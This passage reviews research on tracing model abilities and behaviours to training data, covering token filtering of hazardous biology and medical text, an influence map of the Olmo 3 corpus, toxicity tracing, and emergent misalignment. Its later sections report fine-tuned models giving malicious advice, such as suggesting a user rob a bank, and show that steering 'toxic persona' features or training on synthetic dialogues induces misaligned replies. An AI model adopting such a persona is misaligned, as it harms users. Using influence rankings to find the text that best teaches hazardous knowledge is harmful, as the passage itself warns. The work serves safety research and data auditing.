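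This is good evidence that the scores pick out tokens that matter more than average. The figure of 21 is less certain, because it comes from dividing by a tiny number. If the random removal had raised the loss by 0.006, the ratio would have been 10. Quirke and colleagues also report the change in loss but not the change in accuracy or how far fine-tuning had lowered the loss, so it is unclear whether the top tenth of the tokens accounted for most of what the model learned or only a modest part.

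A random tenth of any text is largely ordinary words and punctuation, so it is a weak control. A better one would be a tenth chosen by topic, such as the most technical biological terms. If removing those terms did as much damage as removing the tokens MAGIC selects, a word list would serve an auditor just as well.

The same questions apparently served both to score the tokens and to measure the effect of removing them. Some tokens may therefore help models with those particular questions, or with the way they are asked, but add little knowledge of hazardous biology in general. Even papers with false content often raised the filtered models' scores, which makes this plausible. Scoring tokens on half the questions and measuring the effect of removing them on the other half would help to settle it.

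Another experiment in the June version shows that comparing gradients can easily match texts by style instead of content. Quirke and colleagues invented facts about 250 people and trained a model on them, with some written in mock-Shakespearean prose and others in legal language. They then asked in legal language about facts that the model had read only in the Shakespearean style. A plain comparison of gradients put the right source in its top five for 0.8% of the questions, and the result it ranked first matched the style of the question 73% of the time. TrackStar found the source for 15%. The researchers did not run MAGIC on this task.

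Quirke and colleagues don't report the computing time for the biosecurity run, but it must have been short compared with pretraining. At the speed of the original Deep Ignorance training, 130 million tokens would take less than four processor-hours, and MAGIC would multiply that by three to five. The run used more precise, slower arithmetic, so the actual time may be several times longer. Even 100 processor-hours would cost only about $200.

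The method's low cost also makes it available to people with bad intentions, who could use a ranking meant for removing hazardous text to find the text that best teaches a model hazardous knowledge. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that data curation is dual-use. They did not release the trained model, and they say that its abilities don't exceed those of the unfiltered Deep Ignorance models.

### Removing medical tokens from pretraining

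Rathi and Radford (2026) tested fine-grained removal during pretraining in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, five months before Bergson. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web text. Models of this size are too weak for tests of dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve the rest of biology.

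To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They ran it on Gemma 2 9B, had Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600 of those. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

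Labelling a whole corpus this way would be too expensive, so Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier based on a much smaller model with 224 million parameters. During pretraining, they did not train the model to predict the tokens that the classifier flagged. In one method they left those tokens in the text, and in the other they replaced them with a blank marker. For comparison, they trained other models on text after using a similar classifier to remove whole documents.

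An unfiltered model needs only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the loss on medical text of the largest model trained with the blank marker. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. In a separate test with 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. For the same reduction in medical ability, removing tokens reduced biology ability less than removing documents did.

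The 7,000-fold figure probably exaggerates token filtering's advantage over document filtering. A model that was never trained to predict medical words will predict them badly, however much it has learned about medicine, and Rathi and Radford accept that the loss makes one of their two ways of filtering tokens look more effective than it is. The gap was smaller on multiple-choice questions. Document filtering also brought scores on two medical exams close to chance, although token filtering lowered scores further on one of those exams and on the medical part of MMLU.

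Token filtering was also harder to undo when Rathi and Radford retrained the models on medical papers. The largest model with blanked-out tokens needed nearly nine times as much text as the document-filtered one to match the unfiltered model.

Token labels would be harder to get for hazardous biology, since small models may have no features that separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, which filtered only slightly worse than classifiers trained on token labels. But even a small increase in the rate of random label errors made filtering much less effective, unless they also filtered more aggressively, which somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

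### Finer than a topic?

Rathi and Radford showed that a developer can remove a topic by filtering tokens rather than whole documents. But their classifier flags tokens for being about medicine, whether or not the model learned anything from them. They point out that some influential tokens may not look medical, and suggest filtering by measured influence as a next step.

Quirke and colleagues measured influence mostly within text that specialists had already selected for its topic. Their result shows that influence is uneven within hazard-related papers, but not that MAGIC could find those papers in a corpus where they are rare, or that the influential tokens differ from the obviously technical ones. The experiment also doesn't show where the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model got its knowledge, because it traced what a filtered model learned afterwards.

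EleutherAI could investigate that directly by repeating the unfiltered model's midtraining and differentiating through it. This would cost three to five times as much as midtraining alone, or about $9,000 to $14,000 at the earlier price of $2 per processor-hour. Outsiders can't do the same without the text that O'Brien and colleagues withheld.

MAGIC quickly becomes expensive for pretraining. One query over a complete Deep Ignorance training run would cost roughly $90,000 to $160,000, and one over Olmo 3 Think 32B about $8 million to $14 million. The auditor would also need the original data order and training code. Without them, MAGIC works only on fine-tuning that the auditor carries out, as Quirke and colleagues note for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen.

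Approximate methods are more realistic for a full corpus, and the software for them is getting faster. *DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library in each test and can score text with models of 110 billion parameters on four H200 processors. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the K-FAC method, it scored 92 passages per second, each 512 tokens long, against 0.8 for Bergson, partly because only dattri-LLM compressed the curvature estimates. At 92 passages per second, scoring the 550 billion tokens of a Deep Ignorance run would take the four processors about four and a half months. That is roughly 13,000 processor-hours, slightly fewer than the training took.

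There is also some evidence that an approximation can match MAGIC. The developers of dattri-LLM used it to apply the AdamW method of Deng and colleagues to GPT-2, then compared the method's scores with the measured effects of leaving out single passages. The rank correlation was 0.845, against 0.833 for MAGIC, and the scoring took less time. However, the model was trained on only 512 short passages, in 16 steps.

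Neither study includes a comparable token-level test for chemistry or cybersecurity. Biology may be the easiest case, because a token-level search for the sources of hacking skill might return small contributions from an enormous amount of harmless code.

Rathi and Radford also didn't test models above 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering worked better as their models grew, but they warn that it could become less effective in much larger ones.

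## A map of which parts of the Olmo 3 corpus support which abilities

Scoring every document in a pretraining corpus takes a lot of compute, and the scores of single documents are unreliable. An auditor can avoid both problems by scoring a sample of each kind of text and comparing the average scores. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues did this in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026) to map which kinds of text in Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3 7B, support social reasoning and which support scientific reasoning. They didn't test any hazardous capabilities, but an auditor could try the same procedure with a benchmark such as WMDP-Bio.

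### Sorting the documents

The Dolma 3 training mix repeats its better documents, so Matlin and colleagues first removed the repeats, leaving 1,263,587,168 unique documents. They then used the existing WebOrganizer classifiers to give each web page and PDF one of 24 topics, such as health or literature, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. Each of the 576 combinations of topic and format is a bin. The other 13% of the documents come from collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, and have no bin because WebOrganizer's categories only suit web text.

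The bins differ enormously in size. Academic writing about science and technology has 44 million documents and 14% of the classified tokens, while technical documentation about social life has 436 documents. Matlin and colleagues took 10,000 documents from each bin, or all of them if there were fewer. The sample has 5,678,621 documents and about 10.5 billion tokens:

5,678,621 / 1,263,587,168 ≈ 0.45% of the unique documents

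The share of each bin that was sampled ranges from 0.02% for the largest to 100% for the smallest. Equal-sized samples let researchers measure a small bin about as precisely as a large one, but the results describe a typical document of each kind, not how much each kind contributed to the model in total.

### Averaging the scores

The four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that separate subject from type of ability:

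| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social | SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | MMLU Social Sciences |
| Scientific | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MMLU STEM |

Matlin and colleagues used TrackStar to score every sampled document against every benchmark. Because they considered single-document scores too noisy to interpret, they averaged them by bin:

S(b, k) = (1/|D|) Σⱼ (1/|Q|) Σ_q s(j, q)

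Here s(j, q) is the score of document j for question q, D is the set of sampled documents in bin k, and Q is the set of questions in benchmark b. The formula averages each document's scores over all the questions, then averages the results over the bin's sampled documents. Matlin and colleagues then put each benchmark's 576 averages on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a bin at +2 is two standard deviations above the average bin. The gradients of a strongly negative bin tend to oppose those of the questions, but this doesn't mean that the text is harmful.

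Averaging scores over 10,000 documents shrinks independent errors by a factor of 100 but doesn't reduce errors that the documents share. For example, if TrackStar overrates a certain page layout, it overrates every page with that layout in a bin. Averaging also hides exceptions, because 50 crucial documents among 9,950 irrelevant ones barely change the mean.

### Social and scientific reasoning

Documentation (technical writing such as manuals and source code) is the most supportive format for both MMLU benchmarks and ARC-Challenge, with averages between +1.97 and +2.40. Customer support is the most supportive format for SocialIQA, at +1.07, followed by documentation at +0.44. Literature and social life topics score positive for SocialIQA but negative for the other three benchmarks. News articles score below average for all four.

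SocialIQA's scores across the 576 bins have correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other benchmarks, which correlate with each other at 0.53 to 0.86. (On the study's project page, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, put the lower end at 0.76. But they also report that the two groups of correlations differ by 0.52 on average, which is only possible with the lower figure.)

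Much of this contrast comes from one bin, customer support about literature, which is mostly short questions and answers about book clubs. It scores +16.0 for SocialIQA, −7.3 for MMLU Social Sciences, −5.8 for MMLU STEM and −1.9 for ARC-Challenge. SocialIQA's 576 scores have a standard deviation of 1, so their squares add up to 576, and this bin accounts for 256 of that. Without it, SocialIQA's average correlation with the other benchmarks would rise from 0.12 to about 0.36. SocialIQA would still differ most from the other benchmarks, but by about half as much. Customer support would also drop to +0.42, just behind documentation.

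The book-club bin also affects another main finding. Matlin and colleagues conclude that social and scientific text separate more sharply for reasoning than for knowledge, because the largest difference between topics is 0.91 for the reasoning pair (for literature) and 0.63 for the knowledge pair. Without that bin, the difference for literature falls to about 0.17, and the largest difference for reasoning becomes 0.67 (for travel), barely above the 0.63 for knowledge.

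A bin like this is weak evidence for a general claim. It has about 34,000 documents in the whole corpus, less than a thousandth of a percent of the classified tokens. The format classifier is right about 92% of the time, which is good for common formats but may not be good enough for rare combinations. If it mistook only one in 300 of the corpus's 10.7 million pieces of literary creative writing for customer support, those errors alone could account for every document in the bin. Matlin and colleagues also weighted the bins by token count, and technical text and tutorials then contributed the most to SocialIQA.

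Some bins score high on almost every benchmark. Industrial documentation ranks first for three of the benchmarks and second for SocialIQA. Documentation about politics scored well above average on nearly all of a dozen tests of social reasoning, but it scored just as well on the scientific benchmarks used as controls. An auditor who looked only at the top bins for one benchmark could mistake such a bin for a specific source of the ability. The difference between a bin's scores on two benchmarks is more informative.

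### The unlearning check

Matlin and colleagues tested whether the scores identify text the model depends on by making the model unlearn some of that text. They added a small set of weights and trained them to make the model worse at predicting 200 chosen documents while preserving its performance on text from other topics. They stopped training once the model predicted the documents as badly as the original model predicted scrambled versions.

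For each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the 200 documents that scored highest for a benchmark to unlearning 200 random documents on the same topic. They ran each comparison three times, which gives 72 pairs per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy, in percentage points, the model lost from unlearning the high-scoring documents than from unlearning the random ones. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the scores if choosing documents by score made no difference.

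| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Median extra loss | 95% interval | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 | 0.00001 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.028 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.227 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | above 0.99 |

The result is strong for SocialIQA and remains significant, though less strongly, under a stricter test that counts each topic once (p = 0.022). The result for MMLU STEM is weak, since the interval includes zero and the effect is not significant under the stricter test (p = 0.227). MMLU Social Sciences shows no sign of an effect. For ARC-Challenge, the random documents did slightly more damage than the high-scoring ones.

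This comparison tests the ranking of documents within a topic, not the map. If the map is right, unlearning text from a high-scoring bin's topic should hurt the matching benchmark more than unlearning text on other topics. The evidence for that is poor. Industrial documentation is the top bin for both MMLU benchmarks, but when Matlin and colleagues unlearned 2,000 documents on industrial topics, those scores changed at most a tenth as much as scores on the other benchmarks did on average. Unlearning random documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as unlearning a typical topic, and more on ARC-Challenge.

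The map also did not match the unlearning results on a later test of social understanding, which covers hints, faux pas and similar situations. Unlearning text about social life lowered the model's score by 12 or 24 percentage points, depending on how Matlin and colleagues scored the answers, while unlearning scientific text lowered it by almost nothing. The drop from unlearning social life text was by far the largest effect in the study, although some parts of the test are poorly suited to the base model. But social life had only a middling influence score for this test, so someone relying on the map would have looked elsewhere for the source. Across all 24 topics, the rankings by influence and by unlearning effect had a correlation of about zero.

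### Why unlearning is not retraining

In principle, unlearning should produce the model that training without the chosen documents would have produced. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that such a model could still get some of the removed examples right by generalising from the rest of its training data. The Olmo 3 study's stopping rule doesn't account for this, because it continues unlearning until a page is as hard to predict as a scrambled version. A model that was never trained on a particular page about book clubs would still predict it far better than a scrambled version, since it would have learned English and trained on similar pages. Unlearning to that point therefore removes more than the model learned from the page.

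If Ai2 had left 200 of the 1.26 billion documents out of the corpus, the effect on SocialIQA would almost certainly have been too small to measure. Unlearning 200 documents lowered the score noticeably because it also damaged what the model had learned from many similar documents. The check can therefore show that the model uses the same internal mechanisms for SocialIQA as for the high-scoring documents, but it can't show how training without those documents would have changed the model.

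Unlearning can also remove too little, as circuit breaking did in the Deep Ignorance experiments. Matlin and colleagues did not check whether further training would restore the lost accuracy. They call the unlearning results partial validation and don't claim to have identified individual documents as causes.

### Predicting the effect of a group

Bin averages also ignore overlap between documents. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, present a competing method that scores a whole set of documents at once and subtracts a penalty for overlap. In simplified form:

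value of a set = sum of the documents' relevance scores − λ × (length of the sum of their vectors)²

Each document's vector is a short summary of what the model computes when it reads the document and of its errors in predicting the text. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is ¼ and each document has a relevance of 1 and a vector of length 1, one document is worth 1 − ¼ = 0.75. The vectors of two identical documents add up to length 2, so the pair is worth 2 − ¼ × 4 = 1, only 0.25 more than one copy. If the two vectors are at right angles, the squared length of their sum is 2, so the pair is worth 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1.5, as much as the two documents separately.

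Min and colleagues checked their predictions by retraining, which the Olmo 3 study did not do. They trained a 50-million-parameter model on many subsets of a 10-billion-token pool and compared its actual performance with each method's predictions. The table gives the average rank correlation over five benchmarks.

| Method | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.051 |
| TRAK | 0.118 |
| TracIn, which compares gradients at several checkpoints | 0.174 |
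| GRASP | 0.361 |
| GRASP's relevance scores alone | 0.086 |
| GRASP with the overlaps shuffled | 0.237 |

The last row is a negative control, a version of the method that should fail if the method works for the proposed reason. Min and colleagues kept all the measured overlaps between pairs of documents but assigned them to the wrong pairs. The correlation fell by 0.12, so knowing which documents overlap helps. But the shuffled version still did far better than the relevance scores alone, so much of the improvement must have some other cause.

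GRASP is also fast. Preparing the scores took 0.27 days, against 2.2 days for TracIn, and scoring 100,000 candidate sets then took five seconds. But it is not yet accurate enough to settle an audit. Given two subsets, it picked the one that produced the better model 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On one benchmark, its advantage over the relevance scores alone disappeared when little text was removed. The correlation was 0.49, against 0.17 for the relevance scores, when the subsets kept 80% of the pool, but both were 0.21 when the subsets kept 99%. An auditor who wants to remove a narrow category of hazardous text is closer to the 99% case.

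Min and colleagues did not include TrackStar in the comparison, and a model with 50 million parameters is far too small to have hazardous knowledge. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same data, because the company's internal rules prevent it from sharing the corpus.

Min and colleagues also sorted their documents with WebOrganizer. For a benchmark of science questions, GRASP gave negative values to notices, support pages and FAQs. In the Olmo 3 study, however, legal notices were the second most supportive format for MMLU STEM. The two studies used different models, corpora and questions, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but an auditor should be wary of a surprising result for a bin until a second method reproduces it.

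### What the map cost

Matlin and colleagues used the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors. At the $2 per processor-hour used earlier, that would cost about $74,000.

| Phase | Processor-hours | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting documents by topic and format | 8,000 | The whole corpus |
| Computing document gradients | 20,000 | The sample |
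| Question gradients, curvature estimates and trial runs | about 1,700 | Neither grows with the corpus |
| Unlearning | 6,000 | 24 topics, several conditions |
| Testing the models | 500 | Four benchmarks and some extra tests |

The sample is 0.45% of the corpus. In a full map, only the time for document gradients would grow in proportion to the number of documents, from 20,000 hours to about 4.5 million. The sorting already covers every document, and the hours needed for unlearning depend on the number of topics and conditions. Multiplying the sample's total hours by 222 would therefore overestimate the time for a full map, at 8 million hours.

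Even that figure depends heavily on the software. The study processed about 146 tokens per second on each processor, while the Deep Ignorance models, which are about the same size, trained at nearly 10,000. The dattri-LLM paper reports scoring text with a 7-billion-parameter model at almost 12,000 tokens per second per processor. At that speed, the roughly 2.1 trillion tokens of classified text would take about 50,000 processor-hours, not much more than the whole study used.

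A full index may not be necessary, because the precision of a bin's average depends on how many documents the researchers sample from it, not on how many the corpus contains. At the study's speed, 10,000 more documents would take about 35 processor-hours and cost about $70. Adding a benchmark would take very little extra computation, since the question gradients took only 20 hours for all the benchmarks together and the scoring runs on ordinary processors.

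### What a hazard map would need

A similar map for hazardous knowledge would require a model that has such knowledge. Matlin and colleagues checked that Olmo 3 7B scored above chance on each extra benchmark before they interpreted its influence scores. They set aside a moral judgment test on which it scored 42.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and treated another test with caution because its margin of error included chance. The older OLMo 2 7B scores well above chance on WMDP-Bio, so Olmo 3 7B probably does too. The auditor should still use the harder questions or the completion version, because otherwise the map may show where the model learned to take multiple-choice tests.

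The map would also need a control benchmark on harmless biology. If text supports the harmless and hazardous benchmarks equally, it probably teaches biology in general. Comparing how much text supports each benchmark would help identify the text that matters more for hazardous biology.

WebOrganizer's categories are too broad for this purpose. Its science topic combines physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics and engineering, and its health topic runs from medicine to wellness. A random sample would also miss most of the relevant documents. If the 44 million documents in the bin for scientific academic writing include as many hazard-related papers as the 24,453 that Li and colleagues collected, a sample of 10,000 would contain five or six of them, far too few to affect the average. The auditor would need to sample separately from narrower bins for fields within biology. A hundred such bins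 would cost about $7,000 at the study's speed, not counting the cost of sorting documents into them.

The existing map leaves out midtraining, the separate collection of scientific papers, and the code collection, which matters for hacking skill. Any of these could be a source of dangerous capabilities.

Min and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses attribution to govern training data report uncertainty, negative controls and failures, and not treat an attribution score as proof that one document caused a behaviour. A good negative control for a hazard map would be to remove a similar amount of unrelated science, which Deep Ignorance did not do. If that lowered the WMDP-Bio score as much as removing the top-ranked bins, the ranking would be no use for finding the source of the ability. Each removal should be tested by retraining the model, at least through the last part of pretraining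 from a saved checkpoint, which Olmo 3's published data and code make possible.

The Olmo 3 map still needs replication. Matlin and colleagues are repeating the analysis on the 7-billion-parameter Comma model and on another fully open model, DCLM 7B, but list both results as pending. They plan to publish the bin averages but withhold the scores of individual documents. This reduces the risk of misuse, but an auditor who wants to examine the documents behind a bin will have to recompute the scores.

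## Toxic and misaligned behaviour traced to web text

The experiments described so far mostly traced models' knowledge and abilities rather than harmful behaviour. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to trace toxic language in small models to their web training text, then retrained the models to check the result.

### From toxic documents to toxic tokens

They trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, on one billion tokens of OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. To trace toxicity in general rather than a single insult, they averaged the gradients of many toxic sentence endings from a public benchmark. They scored every training document against that average with the method of Grosse and colleagues, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

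Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 21%, and accuracy on LAMBADA fell by 13%.

One cause was that the query's gradient partly reflected ordinary language, since a toxic sentence also contains commas and words like "the". Documents could therefore score high for harmless reasons. To correct for this, Coalson and colleagues subtracted the average gradient of harmless sentence endings.

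The other cause was the use of whole documents as the unit of data. Suppose that token scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and that each token of an abusive passage scores 3 points higher. In a document of 1,000 tokens, a ten-token abusive passage adds 30 to the total score, but chance alone gives that total a standard deviation of about 32. The document is therefore hard to distinguish from a harmless one by its score, although the ten tokens stand out when scored separately. Removing the document would also discard 990 harmless tokens.

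IF-Guide, the method that came out of this, scores each token and looks at the top 1%. A harmless token can get that far by chance, so the method starts with documents that contain many high-scoring tokens. It also takes the tokens next to them, and stops once it has selected 2% of the corpus. The selected tokens stay in the text, but the training objective changes:

loss = −(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + (sum of log p over selected tokens)

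Here p is the probability the model gives to each token. Training lowers the loss, so it makes ordinary tokens more probable and the selected ones less probable.

The table gives the results for Pythia-160M. The model completed each prompt 25 times, and a classifier scored the completions for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Training | Worst score per prompt, average | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | LAMBADA |
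| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.557 | 56.0% | 25.8 | 45.0% |
| Without documents that contain banned words | 0.413 | 39.0% | 25.6 | 43.3% |
| Without documents the classifier rated toxic | 0.339 | 30.4% | 25.6 | 44.0% |
| IF-Guide | 0.101 | 5.4% | 26.8 | 43.3% |

Across four models with up to about a billion parameters, IF-Guide cut the average worst toxicity score by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. It also reduced implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping, which word lists tend to miss. For Pythia-1B, IF-Guide lowered the worst implicit toxicity score from 0.548 to 0.245, while the classifier filter lowered it to 0.404.

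### How much the finer unit explains

Removing whole documents can work. The classifier filter did this and lowered the worst score by 39%, far more than removing the most influential tenth did. The filter had some advantages, since Coalson and colleagues used the same classifier to grade the models and replaced the removed documents with clean text. Still, the document-level influence scores seem to have been a large part of the problem.

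Another difference is that IF-Guide trains the model not to produce the text it finds, whereas document removal only leaves that text out of training. The several-fold improvement therefore combines a better choice of text with a stronger treatment, and the figures don't separate their effects.

Because of the penalty, the improvement is also weak evidence about where the toxicity came from. Coalson and colleagues applied IF-Guide to Pythia-2.8B, which EleutherAI had already trained on the Pile, by training it further on OpenWebText. Toxicity fell sharply there as well. The model had learned its toxic language from the Pile, so penalising tokens in one collection can suppress a habit that came from another. (The Pile includes similar web pages, so the two may overlap.)

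The model may not have lost the ability to produce toxic text either. Coalson and colleagues computed the direction in Pythia-1B's internal activations that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. After IF-Guide training, shifting the activations in the opposite direction made the model complete every prompt with toxic text. They interpret the direction as suppressing toxicity, which suggests that the model had learned to withhold toxic text it could still produce.

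The side effects grew with model size. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, perplexity rose by 29% and LAMBADA accuracy fell by 12%. Removing half the documents did about as much damage to Pythia-160M. Coalson and colleagues expect larger training sets to reduce the side effects.

Scoring the corpus was practical because a small model could select the tokens for a larger one. On one H100 processor, scoring one billion tokens took 145 hours with Llama 3.2 1B. Using Pythia-160M and some shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours, with similar results. At that speed, scoring the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 44,000 processor-hours, or $89,000 at $2 an hour. Matlin and colleagues note that the experiments don't establish whether the method works on a different corpus, or whether it outperforms a token classifier that needs little compute, once the compute used to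 calculate influence is included.

### Emergent misalignment

A toxic sentence in training has an obvious connection to a toxic sentence in the output. Some harmful behaviour has no such connection to the data that triggers it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" here means that a model shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. (Researchers also use the effect to test methods for filtering fine-tuning data, as in *Concept Influence* (2026).)

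*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Nothing in the car advice teaches that, so presumably the model learned during pretraining how a character who says such things talks, and fine-tuning made it talk like that character.

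A reinforcement learning experiment supports this explanation. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a number, with no text to imitate, so most of the content of the new behaviour must already have been in the model.

To find the character inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool with which Rathi and Radford labelled medical tokens. At each token, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of fixed directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

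activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction and each a is its strength at that token. Almost all the strengths are zero at any token. A direction together with its strength is a feature. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which its strength is high.

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They looked for features that had become stronger after the harmful fine-tuning, then changed those features by hand to see which affected the model's behaviour. The feature that had the largest effect, which they named "toxic persona", is strongest in pretraining text where a morally questionable character is speaking.

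However, the published examples of such text come from an open dataset, not from the data OpenAI used to train the autoencoder. Even for OpenAI's own model, readers see only the kind of document that activates the feature.

### From features to a million web pages

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such features to the web. They studied four open-weight models for which other researchers had published sparse autoencoders.

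They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned a second copy on good answers about the same subject. To measure misalignment, they sampled 30 replies to each of eight open questions and had GPT-4o-mini score them for alignment and coherence. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and subject. The copies trained on good answers almost never did.

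Next, they compared feature strengths in the two copies, which cancels out changes that come from the subject alone. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and requests to jailbreak the assistant (get around its safety training) had grown stronger, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity had weakened. The researchers read feature descriptions and picked about 30 promising features per model.

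A feature can grow stronger without affecting the model's behaviour, so Vetter and colleagues tested each one by steering. They added a multiple of the feature's direction to a well-behaved model's activations at every token and asked the model the same eight questions. The table gives the highest rates of misaligned replies. For steering, it includes only settings where at most 10% of replies were incoherent.

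| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Steering a misaligned model in the opposite direction could bring its rate of misaligned replies close to 1%. Steering with features drawn at random from those that had also grown stronger caused misalignment in fewer than 1% of replies on average. This is good evidence that the chosen features affect the behaviour, though how much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how well steering with it worked.

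Finally, Vetter and colleagues looked for text that activates the features. They ran a million web pages from Dolma 3, spread evenly over 24 topics, through each model and ranked the pages by each feature's average strength across all of a page's tokens. This took up to about eight days for Gemma 3 27B.

Many of the top pages described villains, often on fan sites about fictional characters. Others were about domination and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports about vigilantes. Features related to sarcasm responded to mocking or cynical writing on almost any topic, and for some features no topic made up more than 10% of the top pages, so a topic filter would miss most of that text.

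### Training on the retrieved pages

If these pages are the kind of text that created the persona, training on them might bring it out. Vetter and colleagues tested this with three features. For each feature, they used language models to filter the top 50,000 pages by quality and harmfulness and to write a user question that each page could answer. They kept the 1,000 best question-page pairs. In one version, GPT-4o-mini only cleaned up each page, keeping its content and tone. In the other, it wrote a new question and answer inspired by the page. They also repeated the procedure with random pages.

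The table shows the share of misaligned replies after training on 1,000 pairs at the same learning rate.

| Training text | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved pages, cleaned up | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic dialogues based on retrieved pages | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic dialogues based on random pages | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written pages do not reliably induce misalignment, whatever their subject, and that either the dialogue format or the phrasing of machine-written text matters. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that ordinary human-written data made GPT-4o misaligned only once the model had become slightly incoherent.

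The cleaned-up human-written pages left 73% of Gemma 2's replies and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, which complicates the result because an incoherent reply can't count as misaligned. Among coherent replies, Gemma 2's misaligned share was similar with the human-written pages (about 9%) and the synthetic dialogues (about 7%), while Gemma 3's was lower with the human-written pages (about 7%, against 12%). With gentler training that kept the models coherent, though, the human-written pages produced almost no misalignment.

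The retrieved content seems to matter in the synthetic version, since dialogues based on random pages had less effect. Vetter and colleagues attribute most of the misalignment to the content. That fits Gemma 3, where random pages produced 38% of the effect, but not Gemma 2, where they produced 60%.

Neither outcome is enough to determine where the persona came from. A thousand pages at the end of training may not bring out a persona that the model learned from millions of pages during pretraining. A synthetic dialogue can also bring out a persona without resembling the text the model learned it from, as the car advice did. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may simply attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, in which case the synthetic data only selects something the model has already learned.

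### The limits of a proxy corpus

The developers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used Dolma 3 as a proxy corpus. They argue that it is probably similar to the unpublished data, because pretraining corpora are mostly web crawls. This is reasonable for common kinds of text. If one large sample of the web contains many villains, others probably do too.

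But a proxy can't show that a model was trained on a particular page, or how often and at what stage. It also can't reveal what a developer added or filtered out, such as licensed books or synthetic data. An auditor therefore couldn't use the ranking to tell Google which documents to remove from Gemma's corpus, or to check afterwards that Google had removed them.

Having the real corpus would solve only part of the problem, because the ranking measures how strongly a finished model responds to a page. A villain story written after training could activate the feature as strongly as any page in the corpus. One experiment also shows that the retrieved pages are not specific to one model. Dialogues based on pages retrieved with Gemma 3's feature made Gemma 2 misaligned in up to 10.8% of replies, more than dialogues based on pages retrieved with Gemma 2's own feature did.

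With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could at least rank text that the model was trained on. They could also use its checkpoints to find when the feature appeared during training. The direct test would be to add or remove such pages during pretraining or midtraining, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

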